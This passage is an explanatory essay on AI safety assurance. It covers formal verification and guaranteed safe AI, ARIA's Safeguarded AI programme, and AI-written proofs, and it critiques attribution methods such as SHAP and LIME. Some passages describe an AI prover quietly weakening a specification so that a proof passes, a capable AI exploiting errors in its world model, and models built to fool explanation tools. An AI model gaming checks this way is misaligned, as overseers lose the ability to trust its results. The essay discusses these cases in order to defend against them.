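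More general requirements are harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that proving an AI system never takes an action that harms someone would require formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for both but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They also regard the gap between what people specify and what they intend as one of the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. This gap matters more when a system searches for the best way to satisfy its specification. For example, a route planner instructed to arrive quickly and stay two metres from every obstacle might send a vehicle along an empty pavement, because neither instruction rules that out.

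### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jeannette Wing, nevertheless want developers of high-risk AI to provide quantitative guarantees. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

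For the braking car, the world model would include the equations of motion, the grip of the tyres, the sensor errors and how obstacles can move. The specification might be that the chance of a collision stays below some figure per hour of driving, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose that figure through collective deliberation. The guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than a proof that nothing bad can happen. If no such limit can be proven, the guarantee can be an estimate of one that becomes more accurate with more computation.

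They argue against relying on tests partly for Dijkstra's reason, that a tester can miss the fatal input. They add that an attacker may be better than the tester at finding it. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Relying on tests also means assuming that future conditions will resemble those of the test. A million miles without an accident suggests that self-driving cars have a low accident rate, but other drivers may behave more aggressively around these cars once they are used to them.

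A comparison with bridges supports the view that an imperfect model of the physical world can be good enough. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison is weaker for highly capable AI, because such a system could search for errors in the model and exploit them, which wind acting on a bridge cannot do.

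People have to understand the world model and the specification, since they must judge whether these are right. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself, as long as the verifier can establish enough about what the network does. This is already true of the ACAS Xu proofs, which hold whether or not anyone can explain the 13,000 constants in each network.

In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only route to AI that is more capable than people and still guaranteed to be under control. They reasoned that such a system might outwit any tester or guard, but it could not do what is mathematically impossible. They therefore proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. AI could write both the program and the proof, and people would need to trust only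 the small checker that verifies the proof.

A theorem makes something impossible only within a model, which weakens this argument. If the model of a chip leaves out its power consumption, a program could leak a secret by varying how much power the chip draws, and every theorem about the model would still be true. Andrew Dickson (2024) made a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs concern symbols, and that for the AI threats that worry people most, nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees. The social world is even harder to model, because a world model for a system that talks to millions of people would have to predict what they will do after talking to it.

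Defenders can reply that every engineering guarantee depends on assumptions, and that the definition of guaranteed safe AI includes this condition. The useful result is that the car will not hit anything if the tyres have at least a specified grip, the readings are off by less than 0.05 and nothing on the road exceeds a specified speed. Engineers can test each of these conditions separately. Researchers can also make the assumptions pessimistic or use several world models at once. While the car is moving, a monitor can compare the assumptions with incoming data and slow the car down when, for instance, two sensors disagree.

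Pessimistic assumptions, however, can require cars to drive very slowly. A pedestrian standing one metre from the edge of the lane could step into it in about two-thirds of a second at a brisk walk. To stop within that time, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second per second with no delay can't be going faster than 19 km/h. Allowing higher speeds on a busy street means assuming that pedestrians mostly stay on the pavement, and sometimes one won't. Relying on such assumptions seems acceptable for a brake, because people can list the main ones and measure how often they fail. Nobody has produced such a list for a general-purpose AI system, so the objection still looks strong there.

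### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Ammann writes in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only with a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposals before they take effect.

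ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme and moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. The programme's leaders had concluded that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned its applied work towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to high-risk AI, on the hypothesis that such AI might not become openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page states that the pace of progress has falsified this hypothesis. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

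By late 2026 Nora Ammann was running the programme and Dalrymple was its technical adviser. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The first round of physical-world projects continues to its scheduled end. In one of these projects, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

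ARIA doesn't cite the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change, and it still lists energy grids and clinical trials as possible uses. But the new focus suits the method, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and nobody has written an equivalent description of a physical setting such as a road.

### Checking each answer instead of the system

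It may be impossible to prove anything useful about all of a large network's outputs and still be easy to check one of them. A certifying algorithm takes advantage of this by returning each answer together with evidence that a simple program can check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and supplies the equation

21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071.

The user checks that 21 divides both 462 and 1,071 and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The answer is therefore correct, however it was produced. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee extended the idea to whole programs with proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it is safe. The receiving computer checks this proof before running the code.

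The car could work similarly. A large network decides how to drive, and before each command takes effect, a checker computes the distance the car would need to stop on a soaked road. If that distance plus 5 metres exceeds the gap to the obstacle, the checker applies the brakes. At 25 metres per second, it would brake 67.5 metres from the obstacle, early enough to prevent the wet-road crash described above. Engineers would need to verify only the checker's few lines of code, and they could replace the network at any time.

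The checker would also fail in fog. At s = 0.9 the car needs 50.6 metres to stop, and the sensor reports the obstacle at 60 metres when it is at 20, so the checker lets the car drive on. The method also needs a safe fallback for rejected commands. Stopping usually works for a car, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. Finally, some answers come with no evidence that a simple program could check. For example, there is no equation to verify when a network reports that a scan shows no tumour, though the hospital can ask a radiologist or do a biopsy.

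A single certificate can sometimes cover a system's whole future behaviour. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that keeps falling until the system reaches its target, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a function exists, the system must settle. Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may be intractable, and suggests training a second network to act as the certificate. The search for that certificate can take a lot of computation and be done by an untrustworthy AI, because only the checker has to be right.

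### Proofs written by AI

For ordinary software, AI systems now do much of this searching. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents that specifies and verifies programs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, applied it to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's encryption protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. They proved, among other things, that a stolen key does not reveal earlier messages.

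In a four-week project, people and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's account that human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs and marked about 1% of the code for people to look at again. The researchers also put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the program. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system proved each faulty version broke a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications were not so weak that any program would satisfy them.

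Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) emphasise in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the proofs concern the compiled program, down to its individual machine instructions. That closes the gap in the braking example between the model that engineers verify and the code that runs, but other gaps remain. The researchers verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, not the phone apps. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they also left out group chats, key generation and leaks through timing or power use, among other things. The proofs assume that the underlying cryptography is sound.

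Other groups report similar progress. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, and estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proves security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

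These proofs all concern programs in which each instruction has a defined purpose, so they could help with the checker in the car but not with the neural network that drives it.

"It never crashes" is also an unusually convenient specification, because it applies to almost any program and can be written without knowing what the program is for. Many serious faults don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. A bank's program might, for example, let one customer read another's statements. To prove that a program has no such fault, someone first has to write the rule down.

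As proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in the specifications. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people audit both, for instance by showing edge cases. In the Signal project, the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine instructions, which the Lean kernel takes as given. That is 250 times less to read than the proof, but still about 520 pages at 50 lines per page.

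AI provers also create a new way for specifications to go wrong. Suppose an agent is struggling to prove that the car brakes whenever s and p are at least 0.6, and adds the condition s + p ≥ 3. Since neither input can exceed 1, no input meets the condition, and the statement is true of every network, including one that never brakes. Lean would accept the proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a successful check establishes only the formal statement, not that the agent kept the statement people intended. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that automatically rejects weakened specifications and invented axioms.

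Gates of this kind protect a good specification, but somebody has to supply it. CryptoProver verified ChaCha20, a widely used encryption routine, against RFC 8439, a public standard that defines exactly what the routine should compute. The designers of a pedestrian detector have no such standard to give the prover, however easy proofs become to produce.

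## Explanations computed after the fact

When s = 0.9, p = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the braking network's score is 0.55 and the car brakes. An engineer who couldn't read the formula could look for the reason with a post-hoc method, which differentiates the trained network or runs it on altered inputs. Most such methods produce an attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the output. For this decision, speed's contribution is zero, positive or negative depending on which standard method is used, even though the car wouldn't brake if s dropped to 0.1 and nothing else changed. The results differ because each method correctly calculates a different quantity.

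### Gradients and local models

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when each input changes slightly on its own. Both ReLUs are active in this encounter, so the score is 2p + 0.1w − 1.1, as in the braking proof, and the gradient is (0, 2, 0.1) for speed, proximity and wetness. The zero is correct, since any speed from 0.8 to 1 gives the same score of 0.55. Below 0.8 the second ReLU, ReLU(s − p), switches off and the score falls as speed decreases, until at 0.25 the car no longer brakes. The gradient doesn't capture this change because it describes the network only at the point where the engineer computes it.

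LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, looks at a neighbourhood instead of a point. It samples altered inputs z, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function g by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) gives more weight to samples close to the original input. The slopes of g are the attribution. As the essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* points out, they describe the fitted line rather than the model, and a standard LIME chart doesn't show how far apart the two are.

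Suppose the engineer samples evenly within 0.1 of each reading and weights all samples equally. The best fit has slopes of about (0.09, 1.91, 0.1). Speed now counts a little, because in one-eighth of this box p exceeds s and the second ReLU is off. Extended to s = 0.1, the line predicts a score of 0.47, but the true score is −0.05. A larger neighbourhood doesn't necessarily help. A line fitted evenly to all possible inputs gives speed a slope of exactly 0, because the two ReLUs cancel when averaged over every proximity.

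### Attributions measured from a baseline

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path to the actual input x from a baseline b, an input chosen to represent the absence of information. The attribution for input j is

(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα.

With an all-zero baseline, the path passes through (0.9α, 0.8α, 0.5α) as α goes from 0 to 1. For the first 59% of the path, s + p is below 1 and the first ReLU is off, so speed affects only the second ReLU and has a gradient of −1. After that, its gradient is 0. Speed's attribution is therefore 0.9 × (−0.59), or about −0.53. Proximity gets 1.13 and wetness 0.05.

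Raising the speed can never turn the brakes off, so −0.53 doesn't mean that speed counted against braking. The network doesn't brake when s + p is 1 or less, and when the sum is above 1, more speed either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The −0.53 comes entirely from inputs along the path at which the car would not have braked.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team. Let v(S) be the score when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

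Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of other inputs. This is the average change in the score when input i switches to its actual value, over all the orders in which the inputs could switch.

Wetness always adds 0.05, so we only need to calculate averages for speed and proximity. The score is −0.1 at the all-zero baseline. Switching speed first lowers the score to −1.0, a change of −0.9. Switching speed after proximity raises it from −0.1 to 0.5, a change of 0.6. These two changes average −0.15. The corresponding changes for proximity are 0 and 1.5, which average 0.75.

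Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, which is 0.65 here. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out the further properties that single out Shapley values, such as giving equal attributions to inputs that contribute equally.

The baseline is still a choice, and changing it can reverse the sign of an input's contribution. SHAP, a widely used tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, typically averages over a background set of inputs. If the background covers all possible inputs evenly, speed gets +0.15 instead of −0.15. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background, and notes a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Varying each input independently tests the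 model on combinations that may never occur. Using only realistic combinations avoids this, but if drivers slow down in the rain, wetness can then get credit for an effect of speed.

| Method | Speed | Proximity | Wetness | What the numbers measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | Rate of change at this input |
| LIME, samples within 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.1 | Slope of the best linear fit nearby |
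| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.53 | 1.13 | 0.05 | Effects added up along the path from zero |
| Shapley, zero baseline | −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Average effect of switching from zero |
| Shapley, even background | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | Average effect of learning the value |

### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input that leads to a different decision. Here it would show what would have kept the brakes off, which the table does not. The usual aim is to find the closest such input, the x′ that minimises the distance from x to x′ subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.

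With the other readings held fixed, the car doesn't brake once proximity falls from 0.8 to 0.525 or speed falls from 0.9 to 0.25. No change in wetness alone prevents braking. Anyone can check these counterfactual claims by running the network, so a counterfactual is always faithful to the one case it describes.

A counterfactual explanation can still give a partial picture. An engineer who sees only the smallest change, the one in proximity, might conclude that speed didn't matter. Which change is smallest also depends on the units, because the network doesn't determine whether a drop of 0.275 in proximity is less than a drop of 0.65 in speed. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) connects explanations of this kind with recourse, which means telling people what they could do to get a different decision. The nearest counterfactual doesn't provide recourse if it requires changing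 something the person can't change, such as a loan applicant's age.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often use attributions as a shortcut to the same information. They take a positive number to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and zero to mean that the input makes no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing. They cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers read Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

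The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, then each feature gets the number it would have got on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include functions with any chosen behaviour near the input and straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. The baseline also has to include points outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

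Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as one input increases slightly. Under these conditions, any rule for deciding satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about models of each kind. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time about every rising model, there is a falling model about which it is right at most 20% of the time. A user who ignores the attribution and guesses "rising" 80% of the time does equally well.

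An example with one input, x = 0.5, and a baseline of 0 shows why. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.4, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 0.5 at x = 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to be f(0.5) − f(0), which is 0.5 for both models, so the attribution can't show that A is rising and B is falling around x = 0.5. The same construction works for any attribution and any local behaviour, because the model can take whatever shape is needed between the neighbourhood and the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since when a model depends on only one of them, that input must get the same attribution as before.

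This worst-case result doesn't apply to someone who already knows that the model is linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always succeeds for small enough changes. But they also prove that failures occur in simple models. For the family f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time for certain baselines.

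They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where the inputs were single pixels, every method was close to random guessing.

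Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. None of the five attributions could show whether a lower speed would have kept the brakes off, but the engineer can find out by running the braking network at s = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with p and w fixed. In these eleven runs, the network brakes only when s is 0.3 or higher.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries are enough. If the output can't change faster than the input, n random queries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability at least

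1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ.

Five queries give 92% for a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one input. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels. Random queries can also miss a thin band of failures, so a safety claim about all inputs still needs a verifier.

### Relevant inputs with a score of zero

Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators object to SHAP on different grounds. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs that, changed together, could change the decision. Equivalently, it belongs to some abductive explanation, a smallest set of input values that provably forces the decision. In the braking example, speed and proximity are relevant and wetness is not, yet the gradient gives speed a score of 0 and wetness a score of 0.1.

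*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can go wrong in the same way. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, only a change in the first can alter the output. To compute the Shapley values, one averages the output over the inputs that are not yet known:

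- with neither known, the average is 0.75;
- with only the first known, it is 1;
- with only the second known, it is 1.25;
- with both known, it is 1.

Learning the first input changes the average by +0.25 or −0.25, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 0. The second input, which can't affect this decision, gets 0.25.

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a similar example, in which a college predicts how many activities each student will join. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, yet for one such student, honours status scores 0 while her home and her subject get non-zero scores. Changing only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme makes honours status the top factor, although nothing about her own case has changed. The most common of the problems the paper lists occurs in over 99% of all functions of four yes-or-no inputs, but the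 complete reversal in the student's case occurs in none of them.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that the early examples might have been rare and that they treated classes as if they were numbers. The same group has since constructed examples with real-valued inputs and outputs, including some with models whose output changes smoothly.

*Null importance* (2026) defends SHAP by arguing that what a zero means depends entirely on the choice of v. In the two-input example, the zero correctly reflects that two effects on an average cancel out. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) objects that proponents promised more, and quotes the early claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. But that claim is about inputs that have no influence on any of the averages, and the second input has some influence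 when the first is unknown. The mathematics is therefore consistent, and the dispute is about how users will interpret the number. The critics are right that it misleads someone asking about one particular decision.

Another defence of SHAP is its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who credit it with significant discoveries in science and business and note that the original paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". A scientist who uses SHAP to choose which hypothesis to test can catch its errors in the laboratory, but a certifier who relies on the SHAP score itself has no such check.

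The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing v (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025, *The Explanation Game*). Their new v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. For the braking network, a set guarantees braking only if it contains both speed and proximity, so speed and proximity each get a Shapley value of 0.5 and wetness gets 0. These values show much better which inputs the decision was based on, but they no longer show that the network's score is more sensitive to proximity than to speed.

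Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, a tool that approximates the repaired scores, on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical top-five rankings, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0 for handwritten digits. They describe the two tools' rankings as having essentially no correlation, but this description fits the digit results better than the iris results.

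*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of models, so a score repaired to always distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones cannot be fast to compute in general. For complex models, nuSHAP therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, and its result is no longer a proof about the model.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

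A more general argument is that an explanation simpler than its model must disagree with the model somewhere. *The Explainability Trilemma* popularises this as a hard limit that regulators have overlooked. The argument rests on the "complexity gap theorem" from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025).

Rao treats an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f. K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Rao proves that for some constant c, if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. This follows because if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

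The theorem is correct but proves less than it seems to, because "simpler" means simpler than the shortest possible program, not simpler than the network as its developers wrote it. An average of a million copies of the braking network would have millions of constants, but the one-line formula would still describe it exactly.

Most post-hoc explanations also don't try to reproduce the whole model. For example, the rule "If s is at least p and s + p is at least 1, the score is 2p + 0.1w − 1.1" is simpler than the full formula and true wherever it applies. Rao also proves that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. *The Explainability Trilemma* acknowledges that a single disagreement between an explanation and the model may be harmless if it concerns an input that never arises. However, a change in the conditions of use could make that input common.

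Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that takes the model's performance into account. Their inequality states, up to small terms, that

log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right outputs given the inputs.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the right output. All the quantities except the explanation's length are averages. If the right outputs are complicated, either the model performs badly or any completely faithful explanation is too long to read. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. The result matters for systems that write text or draw pictures, but the inequality rules out almost nothing for a brake, because the right output is a single yes or no, which takes one bit to write down.

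### Testing the explainers

In 2017 Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues tested explanation methods by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Several methods, including integrated gradients with some baselines, gave very different explanations after the change. Some methods, for example, multiply the gradient by the input, which in the braking network gives proximity a score of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the sensor reported proximity on a scale from 1 to 2 and the network subtracted the extra 1, the car would behave identically, but proximity's score would be 2 × 1.8 = 3.6.

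A year later Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for explanations. They replaced a trained image classifier's constants with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned. A faithful explanation should then change completely, but some popular methods kept highlighting much the same parts of the picture. Those methods were mostly picking out edges, which look plausible to a person whether or not the classifier uses them.

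Developers can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, and in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that recognised such inputs. The classifiers decided by race on real records but followed a harmless rule on the artificial ones, and the explanations often showed only that rule. The Shapley calculation for the braking network is vulnerable to the same attack. Every input it used, apart from the real encounter, had at least one reading of exactly 0, which a noisy sensor would rarely produce. A manufacturer could choose the scores the car returns for those inputs, and so give speed almost any attribution, without changing how the car behaves on the road.

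More recent results suggest the problems persist. *Transparent AI* (2025) lists conflicting explanations of the same prediction among the main obstacles to using these methods in organisations. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Computing Shapley values for words requires substituting something for the words left out, and a common way of doing this gave inaccurate contributions for "plot" and "but".

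*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information. Suppose the car had two speed sensors. One training run might produce a network that relies mostly on the first, and another an equally good network that relies mostly on the second. Explanations that are faithful to each network must rank the sensors differently, so they can't also be stable from one network to the next. The feature that SHAP ranked as most important changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP correctly computes the values for each model, but an explanation approved with one version of a system may not hold for the next, even if the accuracy is the same.

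### Finding faults

Post-hoc explanations are probably most useful for debugging, because an engineer can check what they suggest. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and LIME highlighted the snow. An explanation might similarly suggest that a network for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's watermark. The engineer can test this by removing the watermark from a hundred scans and seeing whether the diagnoses change, which takes only an afternoon if the suspicion is wrong. But an explanation that highlights no such cues doesn't prove that the network ignores them, since an input can get a score of zero and still matter.

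Even the puzzling zero for speed would help an engineer repair the braking network. In the introduction's example, the car failed to brake at s = 0.95 and p = 0.53 on a dry road. The gradient there is again (0, 2, 0.1), so a slightly higher speed would not have triggered the brakes. The engineer could rerun the network at higher speeds, see that the score stays at −0.04 up to s = 1, and trace the fault to the term −ReLU(s − p).

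## Explanations that are part of the model: readable rules and written reasoning

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about a model because the two are separate calculations. One way to avoid this is to have the car run the explanation itself. If the brakes obey a short written rule, that rule is also the description of how the car decides, which leaves little room for the description to be wrong. This argument is much weaker when people apply it to the reasoning that language models often write out before they answer, because most of a model's computation never appears in that text.

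### The braking network as a rule

The braking network is equivalent to a rule of this kind. Let c = 0.1(1 − w), which is 0 on a soaked road and 0.1 on a dry one. The score is then

f = ReLU(s + p − 1) − ReLU(s − p) − c.

If s + p is 1 or less, the first ReLU is 0 and the car doesn't brake. If s + p is above 1, the two ReLU terms together come to s + p − 1 when s ≤ p, and to 2p − 1 when s > p. In both cases this is the smaller of s + p − 1 and 2p − 1, so f is positive exactly when both of them exceed c:

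brake if s + p > 1 + c and 2p > 1 + c.

The property that needed two cases now takes one line to check. If s and p are both at least 0.6, then s + p and 2p are both at least 1.2, while 1 + c is at most 1.1.

The rule also reveals two faults that a verifier would not have reported, because the specification covers neither distant obstacles nor slow approaches. When p is 0.5 or less, 2p is at most 1, so the car never brakes, however fast it is approaching. This is why the car in the wet-road crash began braking too late. The other condition, s + p > 1 + c, causes the car-park fault.

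A readable rule can reveal a fault, but someone still has to fix it, and the fix may cause new problems. If an engineer deleted the condition 2p > 1 + c, the car would brake at top speed on a soaked road as soon as the sensor registered an obstacle. This would prevent the wet-road crash but leave the car-park fault in place, and the car might start braking hard for distant things it would never have hit. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who reads the algorithm will rightly trust it less, but patients with red sports cars are no better off until somebody changes it.

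The translation was easy because the network has only two ReLUs. In principle, anyone could rewrite any ReLU network as an exact list of rules, one for each activation pattern, but the list for one ACAS Xu network could have up to 2^300 entries, too many for anyone to read. Developers who want a readable model therefore usually have to train one that is readable from the start.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

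In the best-known case for readable models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should train such models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. These models include rule lists, small decision trees and sparse linear scores. A sparse score adds up a few whole-number points. One that Rudin helped to design estimates a released prisoner's risk of another arrest. It adds a point for at least two prior arrests, for example, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. The estimated risk ranges from 11.9% for a total of −1 to 95.3% for a total of 4.

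She starts from the premise that explanations of black boxes are unreliable. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Like Rao's theorem, this applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation that cited race could reproduce the predictions quite well even though the model never uses it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score used by American courts. Other explanations are true but give too little detail. In one of her examples, a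 map of the pixels that mattered for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

A readable model avoids all of this, she argues, because it supplies its own explanation. It is also easier to use correctly. COMPAS doesn't take account of how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the model would see that and know to allow for it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error. And when something goes wrong with a black box and its explainer, engineers have two models to debug. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for example, reports that an obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed the sign of every explanation, and describes an automatic test written to catch the error.

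None of this would persuade a hospital if readable models made more mistakes, so the premise that matters most is that they usually don't, at least when the inputs are structured and meaningful, like ages and blood pressures. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth. On data from Broward County in Florida, she reports, three rules were as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for

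- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The comparison with COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin suspects that it would be readable if its owner published it. Her work on New York's electricity grid bears more directly on complexity. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results let her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, and the most accurate models they ended up with were sparse.

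She also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in general. The set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. With finite data this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. This gives developers a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

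Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

### Images, long rule lists and the work involved

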